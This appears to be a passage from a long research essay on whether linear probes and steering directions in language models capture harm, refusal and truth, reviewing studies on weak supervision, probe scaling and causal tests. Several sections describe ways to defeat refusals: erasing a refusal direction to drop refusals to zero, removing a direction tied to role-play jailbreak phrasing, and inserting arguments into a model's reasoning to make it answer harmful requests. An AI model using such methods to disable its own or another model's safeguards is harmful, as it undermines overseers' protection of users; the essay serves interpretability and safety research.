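The two directions also span a plane, which is a subspace of rank 2. A subspace is the set of all points reachable by adding multiples of some vectors, including negative multiples, and its rank is the number of independent directions needed to reach them all. Measured directions are noisy and almost never lie exactly in a smaller subspace, so researchers often report an effective rank, the smallest number of perpendicular directions that account for a chosen share of the vectors' total squared length. In the example, the average direction accounts for 75%, so the effective rank is 1 if the chosen share is 75% and 2 if it is 95%.

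Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *Death by a Thousand Directions* and reached a different conclusion from Zhao and colleagues. They trained separate probes for 55 kinds of harm, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons, on activations from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In all but one layer, the 55 probe directions had an effective rank of 1 at the 95% level, so by this measure harm is very nearly one direction.

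These numbers are hard to reconcile with a cosine similarity of 0.6. If n directions have equal length and every pair has cosine c, the best single direction accounts for a share

(1 + (n − 1)c) / n

of their squared length. For 55 directions, a share of 95% requires a cosine of about 0.95. A cosine of 0.6 gives a share of only 61%.

Different models and methods may explain part of the gap, since Shah and colleagues read activations from all tokens and Zhao and colleagues only from the last instruction token. The choice of harmless examples could also matter a great deal. Shah and colleagues used ten prompts per category and apparently compared every category with the same ten harmless prompts. If the harmless average is at (0, 0) and two harm categories have averages at (10, 1) and (10, −1), the directions to them have a cosine of 0.98, even though the second coordinate separates the categories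 perfectly. The large shared component might be harm or a difference in style between the harmful and harmless datasets. A shared harmless set could inflate Zhao and colleagues' similarities in the same way.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) checks for this problem in a related case. Gemma 2 9B refuses both harmful requests and questions about itself, and the directions from normal requests to these two groups are 75 degrees apart. Comparing the two groups directly, without normal requests as a reference point, also separated them perfectly. Normal requests fell between them, so the angle is not just a product of the shared reference point.

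Shah and colleagues' probes also transferred less well than we would expect if harm were a nearly one-dimensional concept. Mean accuracy was 0.90 on held-out examples from the original data, but 0.65 on school maths problems and harmful requests from another benchmark. The words the probes scored as most harmful included "say", "top" and "stopped".

Steering gives more direct evidence that the categories differ. Zhao and colleagues used the reply-inversion task to test which directions could make Qwen2 call requests involving hate, harassment or violence harmless. That category's own direction succeeded every time, as did the direction for adult content. The average of all the categories' directions succeeded in 52% of cases, and the direction for political campaigning in 32%. Since many people would not call political campaigning harmful, the last result may partly reflect disagreement over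 what counts as harm. The experiment covers only one category of request, but it shows that steering with an average over all categories can work much worse than steering with the category's own direction.

A detector that Zhao and colleagues built from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples also performed poorly on new categories. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version detected 21.5% of the sexual content and 39.5% of the hate content. These rates rose to 94.1% and 91.9% after they added a small number of examples, such as 50, from the category being tested. Most of the new texts were not clear instructions, so the change in format may explain some of the initial failures.

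The Llama 2 version caught about 80% or more of every category without additional examples. Llama 2's category directions are more alike, which Zhao and colleagues suggest helped it generalise. On a separate set of chat messages, it classified only 35.3% of the safe ones as safe, so it may catch most harmful content largely because it flags most content.

### Refusal has more than one direction too

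Later work has also complicated the original claim that a single direction controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions that control refusal but have little effect on replies to harmless requests. They found cones of such directions, with up to five dimensions, in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models.

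A cone contains every combination of its basis vectors with no negative amounts. In the fraud and hate example, the cone is the wedge between the two directions, while the subspace is the entire plane. The distinction matters because reversing a direction that encourages refusal is expected to discourage it. Wollschläger and colleagues made their basis vectors perpendicular, so two directions with a cosine similarity of zero can both control refusal. The similarity of 0.1 between Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness and refusal directions is therefore not enough to show that they represent different concepts.

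Perpendicular directions also need not be independent, because a change along one at an early layer can alter the other after passing through later nonlinear layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore define a stricter condition. They call two directions representationally independent if suppressing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer considered. They found several directions that roughly satisfy this condition and still affect refusal, and in Gemma 2 2B, intervening on more of them at once had a larger effect. They conclude that several mechanisms contribute to refusal. However, they optimised all the directions towards the same target replies, which may limit how distinct these mechanisms are.

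In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) approached the question by finetuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They then fitted a linear map from the model's activations before finetuning to its activations after, and extracted the directions along which training had changed them most.

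At layer 14, the largest of these directions responded mainly to harmful subject matter, such as "divisive ideologies". In later layers, the largest direction predicted whether the model would refuse. Smaller directions responded to how the request was framed. One responded to words such as "imagine" and "fictional", and made refusal less likely. Another responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play jailbreaks. A third responded to prompts that combined an imaginary scenario with an instruction to begin the reply cheerfully. When Pan and colleagues removed this last direction, the model could no longer refuse one family of jailbreaks but could still refuse the others.

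The method only captures what finetuning changed, so these directions are not a breakdown of the concept of harm. Pan and colleagues point out that any existing ability to recognise toxic content might not appear at all. But their results show that training a model to refuse harmful requests can teach it to recognise particular phrasings that happened to accompany those requests.

Models refuse for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), the directions for 11 types of refusal in Gemma 2 9B typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, well below Zhao and colleagues' 0.89. The two figures are compatible because Zhao and colleagues compared only categories of harmful request, while Joad and colleagues included requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The safety-related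 directions were more similar to one another than to the other refusal directions.

Despite these differences, Joad and colleagues found that steering along any of the 11 directions increased refusals in much the same way, including refusals of harmless requests, but the kind of refusal depended on the direction. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports the same pattern from steering a model on a matched pair of prompts. A direction from knowledge-based refusals led the model to cite a lack of knowledge, and one from safety-based refusals led it to cite safety. Arditi and colleagues' single direction therefore still summarizes whether a model refuses, but it doesn't capture why.

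### What would labels from a few categories point at?

Suppose a weak supervisor labels requests as harmful or harmless, and all its harmful examples involve fraud or hacking. At least three concepts fit these labels: fraud and hacking specifically, the component they share with other harms, and whatever makes the model refuse.

How well the labels carry over to other harms depends on how many categories they include. In an idealised version of the earlier example, every category is 60 degrees from every other, and the probe uses the average direction of the m labelled categories. An unlabelled category then scores m/(m + 1) times as high as the labelled ones. This ratio is a half with one labelled category, which is exactly on the threshold, but it rises to two thirds with two and five sixths with five. If all harms were arranged this regularly, a supervisor would need examples from only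 a few categories. But the results for political campaigning and adult content suggest that some categories are much further apart than others, and a supervisor may not know which ones it has left out.

More categories would not help to distinguish harm from refusal. Qwen2 refused 98% of the requests in one standard set of harmful prompts. If a supervisor labels these requests and an equal number of plain harmless ones, and the model answers all the harmless ones, harm and refusal differ on 1% of the examples. If the labels are 70% accurate and their errors are random, choosing harm over refusal with 95% confidence requires about 3,600 labels, by the bound used earlier for choosing between candidates. If the supervisor labels only requests on which harm and refusal differ, the same bound requires 35.

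A weak supervisor is also most likely to make mistakes on those requests. A small model might well label a question about strangling options as harmful, for the same reason that Llama 3 refused it. If the supervisor is right less than half the time on such requests, its labels match refusal more often than they match harm, and collecting more of them makes the problem worse.

Refusal may compete less with harm if the student has not yet had chat training. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares the final refusal direction in OLMo 3 with its nearest counterpart in the pretrained model. Their cosine similarity was 0.155, about twice the level expected from a matched control. The model's representation of moral content, by contrast, had almost reached its final pretrained form before post-training, which then rotated it by about 40 degrees. A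 pretrained model may therefore have moral concepts that weak labels could elicit, but no fully formed refusal direction. A chat model already has a refusal direction that generalises widely. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that refusal directions are roughly parallel across languages, even though models often separate harmful from harmless requests less well outside English.

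Truth appears to be less divided by subject than harm is, since Marks and Tegmark's probes transferred from number comparisons to Spanish vocabulary. The second truth direction, which reverses under negation, cancels out when the training set balances affirmative and negated sentences. This balancing is easy because sentences containing "not" are easy to identify. The additional harm directions correspond to kinds of harm, so cancelling them requires examples of many kinds.

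The evidence for this contrast between truth and harm is indirect, because the truth studies mostly measured how well probes transfer, while the harm studies relied more on angles between directions and on steering. A fairer comparison would train a harm probe on one category and test it on another, with harmless requests on the same topics in both. For fraud, these might include questions about how banks detect it. Without them, a probe could score well by recognising the topic rather than the harm.

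## Do truth and harm become easier to separate as models grow?

The case for weak labels depends on a strong model having a clearer concept of truth or harm than its supervisor does. It would be stronger if probes separated true from false statements, or harmful from harmless requests, more easily in larger models. Easier separation could mean that a probe becomes more accurate on new examples of its training topic, that it transfers better to other topics, or that the margin between the classes grows. The margin is the distance between the classes' average scores relative to the spread of scores within each class.

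The margin between a probe's scores for true and false statements can widen without the AUROC rising much or the probe generalizing better. Suppose the two sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width. If their averages are 1.3 standard deviations apart, the AUROC is 0.82, and at 2.2 standard deviations it is 0.94. At 4 it is already above 0.99, so widening the margin further barely raises it. A wide margin on statements about cities also doesn't guarantee that the probe works on negated ones.

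### Why training accuracy misleads in large models

Larger models usually have more numbers in each activation vector. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 and Llama 3.1 70B has 8,192. A linear probe has one weight for each number, and with enough weights it can fit even random labels.

In 1965 Thomas Cover published a count of the labellings that a linear classifier can fit. Take N points in d dimensions, in general position, which roughly means that there are no accidental alignments among them. There are 2^N ways to label the points yes or no. Without a constant term, a linear classifier can reproduce exactly this many of them:

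C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)]

For four points in a plane, that is 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 possible labellings. In general, the classifier can fit every labelling if N is at most d, and exactly half of them if N = 2d. When d is large, the share of labellings it can fit drops from almost all to almost none as N passes 2d. Adding a constant term to the classifier has the same effect as adding one dimension.

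With 1,000 training statements and activations of 4,096 or 8,192 numbers, a probe can reach 100% training accuracy even if the labels are random. With activations of only 400 numbers, a probe would almost never fit random labels perfectly. Training accuracy could therefore rise with model size even if the representation of truth stayed the same. Training sets this small are common. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on 700 to 1,400 examples in models with 2,304 to 4,096 numbers per activation, and evaluated them on held-out examples.

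Testing on held-out examples solves the problem because coin-toss labels on new statements are unrelated to those in the training set. Any probe gets half of them right on average, however wide the activations are. Bao and colleagues' test of a randomised Llama 3.1 8B is a similar check, since that model was as wide as the real one but its probes stayed near chance.

A linear probe tested on new examples from its training topic can still rely on shortcuts, and the wider activations of larger models may encode more of them. Transfer to other topics is therefore a better basis for comparing model sizes.

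### Truth from Llama 2 to newer families

Marks and Tegmark found better transfer in the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 than in the 7B version. They also plotted the activations for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements along the directions of greatest variation. In the 7B model, the statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller". In the 70B model, true statements separated from false ones along a common direction for both kinds. They suggest that larger models represent more abstract concepts.

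Three models from one family are weak evidence for a trend, and results from newer Llama models complicate it. Within each generation, Bao and colleagues' probes transferred to negated statements on more topics in the larger model. But they also did much better in Llama 3.1 8B than in Llama 2 7B, which is almost the same size and has equally wide activations, so something other than size must explain the improvement. As a measure of separation, Bao and colleagues also divided the variance between true and false statements by the variance within each class. This ratio had a clear peak across topics at layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B, but only for Spanish translations in Llama 2 7B.

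The choice of layer may account for some of the failures. Poulis and colleagues found that in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the general truth direction and the polarity-sensitive one are about equally strong at layer 12, the layer Bao and colleagues used for the base model. A probe trained on affirmative statements at such a layer should score close to chance on negated ones. The general direction dominates by the middle layers, and Poulis and colleagues' probes transferred well to negation. If each model is probed at only one layer, a difference in the depth at which the general direction dominates can look like a difference in ability.

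Poulis and colleagues also tested statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. In the 8B model, a probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Transfer to the harder counting tasks stayed low in all four of their models, which had 2 to 9 billion parameters. Scores on simple facts were nearly perfect, so testing only those facts would not have revealed this limit.

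*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) is the most systematic comparison. Wu and Wei probed 20 base models (models without chat training) from five families, keeping the data and training method fixed. Their truth dataset pairs statements such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" with false versions, in which the answer is replaced by one that is true of someone else. The statements cover 37 relations, such as birthplace or political party. The test relations are absent from the training data, so the test measures transfer to new relations.

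Wu and Wei define probe error as 1 − AUROC. Their main probe reads every layer and every token. After training on a million labels, its error fell from 0.18 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 0.056 in the largest (72 billion). A power law describes the decline:

E(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of size multiplies the error by 0.86. The other families follow the same form at different rates.

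| Family | Models compared | Parameters | Error multiplier per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 0.8B–9B | 0.76 |
| Gemma 4 | 4 | 2B–31B | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 0.5B–72B | 0.86 |
| OLMo 3 | 2 | 7B–32B | 0.89 |
| Ministral 3 | 3 | 3B–14B | 0.93 |

The OLMo figure is weak evidence on whether a power law is the right form, because it is based on only two points, and a line always fits two points. The longer Qwen2.5 series is much better evidence.

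Larger models also needed fewer labels. To cover half the distance from chance to the lowest error it could reach, the probe needed 8,200 labels in the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 240 in the largest. For D labels, Wu and Wei approximate the error as

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

with B = 3,400 for Qwen2.5. With 1,000 labels, this formula gives an error of 0.44 for the smallest model, which is close to chance, and 0.18 for the largest. It is a rough guide, with a typical deviation of 0.03 from the measurements and a worst case of 0.115.

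Wider activations alone can't explain these results. A simpler probe that reads one token at one layer follows the same law for model size, and on a 7-billion-parameter model, it has only 3,584 weights to fit to a million labels. Wider activations also give a probe more weights to learn, so it would ordinarily need more labels.

Larger models also know more facts, which could lower the error even if they represented truth no more clearly, and this explanation is harder to rule out. Wu and Wei deliberately included obscure people and places, and a probe can't detect the truth of a fact that the model never learned. Their sycophancy dataset partly addresses this. In it, a user states a claim, the assistant agrees, and the probe must detect whether the claim is false. Wu and Wei kept only facts for which the instruction-tuned 0.5B Qwen2.5 model accepted the true version and rejected the false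 one. Error still fell with size in every family. But only about one pair in eight passed this filter, and a model that guessed at random would pass one in four, so many of the remaining facts may be lucky guesses. A cleaner test would score each model only on facts that it answers correctly under several phrasings.

Lie detection may improve less with model size than factual judgment does. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) compared Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and found that lie detectors' AUROC was only very slightly higher for the larger models.

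### Harmful requests and their harmless twins

Wu and Wei also used the same data and method across models to study harm. They took harmful requests from 31 public collections and had Claude, Anthropic's model, put each one in ordinary language and write a harmless counterpart on a closely related subject. In one pair, the harmful request is about which printer makes passable "twenty pound notes" at home, and the harmless one replaces that phrase with "stage money notes". The two requests in a pair typically differ by about seven words, so a probe can't succeed by recognising the general topic.

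Two further datasets hide the same requests inside jailbreak prompts or inside documents that an AI agent might read. Probe error fell as models grew on all three datasets, in every model family and for both kinds of probe. This is good evidence that requests of this kind become easier to separate in larger models, at least up to 72 billion parameters.

The harm result is weaker evidence about transfer because the test pairs, though new, came from the same collections and rewriting process as the training pairs, and Wu and Wei did not hold out whole categories of harm. Their truth and harm results therefore measure different things, and a lower error on one would not show that the model represents that concept more generally.

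Harm probes can lose much of their accuracy on unfamiliar data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests clearly outperformed word-based classifiers on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but much of this advantage disappeared on an independent set. On that set, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The paper did not compare model sizes, so it does not show whether larger models would make fewer of these mistakes. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for different harms, but their models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it is also unclear whether these directions move closer together as models grow.

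Wu and Wei do not measure toxicity separately. Their policy-violation dataset includes hate speech and profanity, but the probe must decide whether content breaks a particular clause. Error on that task also fell as models grew, though it followed the power law less closely, possibly because the labels came from a mixture of human votes, category lists and language models.

### Preference models and the good of humanity

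An earlier Anthropic paper, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023), compared preference models of different sizes after finetuning the whole model. A preference model is a language model finetuned to score answers, and developers can use the scores as a training reward. The researchers wanted to know whether a general instruction to do what is best for humanity could replace a list of specific rules.

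A 6.4B model wrote two answers to each of 97,706 generated questions about potentially dangerous traits, such as a stated desire for power. A 175B pretrained model then judged which answer was better for humanity. Preference models with 6.4, 13, 22, 52 and 175 billion parameters were trained on the same set of judgements.

The effect of model size depended on the test. Even the smaller preference models did rather well on 500 pairs of answers where four crowdworkers had agreed which answer was more harmless. On questions about nine dangerous traits, however, performance jumped between 52 and 175 billion parameters, and the general principle seemed to work only at the largest size.

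Another group of preference models learned from rules against five specific traits. The larger models were better at recognising these traits but less accurate on the crowdworkers' harmlessness comparisons. Kundu and colleagues found a similar trend with size when they replaced the specific rules with the general principle and kept the same questions and answers. They suggest that the shared questions and answers explain the similarity.

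The jump on dangerous traits doesn't show that the concept suddenly appears at 175 billion parameters. For the models trained on specific rules, the jump largely disappeared when a 175B model wrote the training answers, and performance stayed lower even at the largest size. The measure also records only which of two answers scores higher, so a gradual change in the scores could look abrupt.

All the labels in these experiments came from a 175B model, which was at least as large as every model trained on them, so the setup was the reverse of weak supervision. The results suggest that larger models can learn more from good labels about subtle traits, but they don't show whether larger models would overcome a weak supervisor's mistakes.

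### How far up does the evidence reach?

The largest models tested by Marks and Tegmark and by Bao and colleagues have 70 billion parameters. Wu and Wei's largest dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, has 72 billion. Wu and Wei also probed five mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. They found that each behaved like a dense model whose size is between the number of parameters used per token and the total, but closer to the total.

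The scaling laws were fitted mainly to base models, while the public uses models with further training. In a smaller test on truth, the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 had lower probe error than the base models at all seven sizes, and their error fell slightly faster with size. Error also fell during pretraining, so parameter count only partly explains why truth becomes easier to detect.

Wu and Wei fitted the laws to a family's smaller models and predicted the next model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. This supports extrapolating to a slightly larger model in a known family, but extrapolating further is much less certain. Four more doublings would take a 72B model to about 1.2 trillion parameters and multiply its error by between 0.33 and 0.75, depending on which family's rate is used.

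Closed frontier models are harder to assess because their developers often don't publish parameter counts or training details, and outsiders can't read their activations. Results from open models make it plausible that simple truths and familiar harms are easy to decode in closed models too, but they don't establish the error rate for any particular closed model or show that its probes would transfer to unfamiliar harms. A developer could measure both by running the same tests on its own models.

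## Does a model act on the truth and harm that a probe can read?

A probe can accurately read a property that the model never uses. Researchers fit the probe's weights separately, so the model's later layers may not respond to the direction the probe finds. For example, a model's activations might encode whether a statement is true, while the layers that determine the next word respond only to how often people write each continuation. A probe could then classify nearly every statement correctly while the model kept repeating popular mistakes. Weak labels could single out the truth direction in such a model, but making its answers truthful would take a further step.

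### Checking the probe

Some of a probe's accuracy may come from what the probe memorises rather than from what the activations encode. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for the part of speech of each word, with 45 possible labels. They then built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same in every sentence, so "the" might always count as a verb. A probe can only learn these labels by recognising each word and memorising its label. They define

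selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe on ELMo scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. The gap between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Because the network can memorise almost any labelling of the words, its accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo.

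A truth probe can also score above chance by relying on memorised words. If some cities appear mostly in true training statements, the probe can use their names to classify new sentences about the same cities.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks are too easy and too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but the control task gives it the same label every time. Researchers can also design a control to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a chain of reasoning would lead to success when copied into another run of the model. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control therefore shuffled the labels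 among activations from the same position. Probes trained on the real labels outperformed this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

High selectivity is evidence that the activations encode the property, but it doesn't show whether the model uses it. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the output changes.

### Erasing and steering

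To erase a concept, researchers remove the part of each activation h that lies along the concept's direction. If u is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the new activation is

h′ = h − (h · u)u.

For example, if h is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). A probe that uses u as its weights now gives every input the same score. To steer a model, researchers instead add a multiple of a direction v:

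h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength.

If erasing a truth direction makes a model's answers less accurate, and erasing random directions doesn't, the model probably relied on information along that direction. That information might not be truth, because one direction can carry several kinds. If the answers stay the same, the model may not use information about truth, or it may have another copy of it. After removing their two truth directions, Bürger and colleagues could still read whether statements about cities were true.

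Steering tests whether pushing a model's activations along a direction is enough to change the output. It doesn't show that the model normally depends on that direction, since a strong push can produce activations that no real text would. A failed attempt is also hard to interpret, because the researchers may have chosen the wrong layer, token or strength.

Both tests need a comparison with random directions. In a reply-inversion test, Reblitz-Richardson steered Llama 3.1 8B along a harm direction and flipped 23% of its judgements. In a repeat that also steered along a random direction at matched strength, the harm direction flipped none.

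A third method, patching, copies activations from the model's run on one input into its run on another, as Marks and Tegmark did with true and false statements. The copied values are at least ones the model produces on real text.

### The gap between probes and answers

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), an influential early study of truth, used all of these ideas except patching and erasure. Li and colleagues tested LLaMA 7B on TruthfulQA, 817 questions that many people get wrong because of misconceptions. They trained a separate probe on each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. The best probe correctly classified 83.3% of question-and-answer pairs as true or false. They report a gap of 40 percentage points between probe accuracy and the accuracy of the model's own answers.

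They then steered the 48 heads with the most accurate probes, at every token of the answer. Their main score multiplies how truthful the answers are by how informative they are, so a model can't score well by always replying "I have no comment". On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA finetuned to follow instructions, steering raised this score from 32.5% to 65.1%.

For the original LLaMA 7B, they also compared several directions at the best strength for each:

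| Steering direction | Truthful × informative |
|---|---|
| None | 30.5% |
| Random | 31.2% |
| Probe weights | 34.8% |
| Difference in means | 42.3% |

The comparison with random directions is good evidence that the difference-in-means direction affects truthfulness. The modest gain from the probe's own weights shows that a direction fitted to classify truth can be poor at changing behaviour.

Steering closed only part of the gap. In another comparison, a few worked examples in the prompt raised LLaMA 7B's score to 49.5%, while steering raised it to 43.5%. Steering also raised the share of true answers from Vicuna, another finetuned version of LLaMA, from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the combined scores imply that Vicuna's informativeness fell from about 93% to 84%.

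The 40-point gap is also between scores on two different tasks. A probe judges a supplied answer and gets half right by guessing, whereas the model has to produce an answer. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) made a fairer comparison in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They sampled 30 of the model's own answers to each question and kept the one a probe scored highest. For some kinds of error on trivia questions, this raised the accuracy of an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B by 30 to 40 percentage points. The gains were largest where the model showed no preference for the correct answer.

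However, Orgad and colleagues found that probes trained on one task rarely beat a simple score based on the model's output probabilities when tested on another task. Transfer was better between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. They conclude that models have several skill-specific truth signals. This is less encouraging than the transfer Marks and Tegmark found from number comparisons to Spanish vocabulary, and Orgad and colleagues' tasks are closer to ordinary use.

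*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) uses the same score to compare a probe with the model's outputs. For each question, the score measures how well a method ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, much like an AUROC. A method that ranks the only correct answer above three of four wrong ones scores 0.75. The internal method is a linear probe on the activations. The external methods use only output probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether it is correct.

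The study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The probe outscored every external method. Its relative advantage averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 to 57% for Gemma 2. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

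This is stronger evidence of a gap than the TruthfulQA comparison. But the probe was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions of the same four types, and the external methods had no such training, so the probe's advantage may partly come from learning the task. A better prompt might also bring out some of the missing answers.

### Encoded, used and reportable

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, helps explain how a concept can be easy to decode but have little influence on what a model says. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) is a shorter account. For each word in the vocabulary, the researchers measured how a small change in an activation affects the model's chance of producing that word, now or later, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts to get one direction per word. An activation's J-space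 component is the part that a few of these directions can reproduce.

Researchers computed an average activation for each of many concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and split each average into a J-space component, which contained 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. They then asked the model to think of, for example, a sport, and swapped one of the two components for another sport's before it answered. Swapping the J-space component put the new sport among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder, rescaled to the same size.

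This result is partly built into the method, which selects directions for their effect on future words. A second experiment is less open to that objection. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model must work out "spider" without saying it. The researchers built difference-in-means probes for such unspoken steps and swapped one concept for another along them. Swapping only the J-space component of the probe direction changed the final answer to match the new concept in 61% of trials. Swapping only the rest of the direction did so in 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

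A probe could therefore be accurate by reading a component that has little effect on the model's reasoning. These experiments used concepts such as countries and animals, so we don't know how a truth direction divides between the two components.

Whether a model uses a representation also depends on the task. For example, the researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. A truth direction could similarly affect a model's answer to "Is this correct?" without affecting what it writes when it isn't asked that question.

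### What drives refusal?

Reblitz-Richardson investigated whether the moral concepts in a chat model's activations influence its refusals. Most of the experiments use the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, because its developer publishes checkpoints from throughout training. Reblitz-Richardson first computed one moral direction from each of three datasets, which contain short stories, fables and everyday moral judgements. The three directions are linearly independent, so they span a three-dimensional subspace.

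The cosine between the moral subspace and its final pretrained form was already 0.869 after 1,000 training steps, and reached 0.999 by the end of pretraining. Chat training changed the moral subspace far less than it changed the refusal direction. The cosine between the versions before and after chat training was 0.757 for the moral subspace and 0.155 for the refusal direction.

Erasing the refusal direction reduced OLMo's refusal rate from 25% to zero, while its moral judgements stayed about as accurate (73% against 75%). The model can therefore judge right and wrong without the refusal direction.

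Reblitz-Richardson tested the opposite dependence, that of refusal on moral content, by copying activations from one request to another (patching) and measuring the change along two directions at the end of the prompt, one for refusal and one for moral judgement. The test used 42 pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, such as a request for help embezzling an employer's money and one for help managing it honestly. Copying only the part of the activations that lies along k moral directions shows how much of the full effect comes from those directions.

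| Moral directions copied (k) | Share of effect on judgement | Share of effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Larger sets of moral directions account for more of the effect on judgement, but their share of the effect on refusal stops rising after three directions. A single harm direction accounts for 0.33 of the effect on refusal, and adding broader moral content does not raise that share. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo's refusals depend on perceived harm and little other moral content.

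The evidence that broad moral content has little influence is stronger than the evidence that harm explains refusal. A share of 0.33 leaves about two thirds of the effect unexplained, and Reblitz-Richardson could not trace the rest to the moral directions either. The sample is also small. The paper gives no confidence interval for the gap between the two columns at each k, and the interval for a related difference runs from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. The test measures movement along a refusal direction, and OLMo refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests in a separate test, so there were few actual refusals to explain.

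In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, moral directions at layer 12 carried 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement, while the harm direction carried only 0.59 of the effect on refusal. Erasing Llama's refusal direction also reduced the accuracy of its moral judgements from 75% to 60%, whereas erasing random directions left it at about 75%. Refusal in Llama therefore seems to draw on much of the same content as moral judgement. The result for Qwen 2.5 7B fell in between, but 19 pairs were too few to make it conclusive.

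Reblitz-Richardson instead changed the reasoning that GPT-OSS 20B writes out before it answers. Inserting an argument that a request was harmful made the model refuse all seven harmless requests tested, and inserting one that a request was innocent made it answer six of ten harmful requests that it had refused.

This is a single-author preprint, and Reblitz-Richardson treats only the OLMo experiment as a full causal test. The models differ in size, training data and design, so we can't tell from the paper why refusal draws on more moral content in Llama. But the contrast still shows that two models can both encode moral concepts and connect them to refusal differently.

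### The same harm in different languages

A model can also act on a concept more reliably for some inputs than for others. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model built for English and Indian languages. They translated 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts into Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, and computed a harm direction for each language. In the middle of the network, the English direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 with the Indian-language directions, which averaged 0.95 with one another. Yet the model refuses harmful requests less reliably in the Indian languages. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a second model with the same problem, complied with 7% of harmful requests in English and an average of 28% in the Indian languages.

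Steering Sarvam along the harm direction at every step of its reply made it refuse 65% of harmful Indian-language requests that it had previously answered. Steering along a random direction of the same size made it refuse only about 13%. The harm direction also caused few refusals of harmless requests (4%). When steering was applied at a single step, its effect disappeared within about two layers.

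Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the model detects harm in every language and that the failure comes later, in turning detection into refusal. Their measurements support this only in part. The harm direction is nearly the same across languages, but the signal is weaker outside English. The difference between the average harmful and harmless activations has a length of 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the other languages, and probes are about 7 percentage points more accurate in English. Steering strengthens the harm signal, so we would expect it to succeed, as it did, if the original signal was too weak. One test would be to reduce the English signal to the strength of the Hindi one. If the model still refused in English, weak detection could not explain the gap in refusals.

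### Why a classifier needs less than a policy

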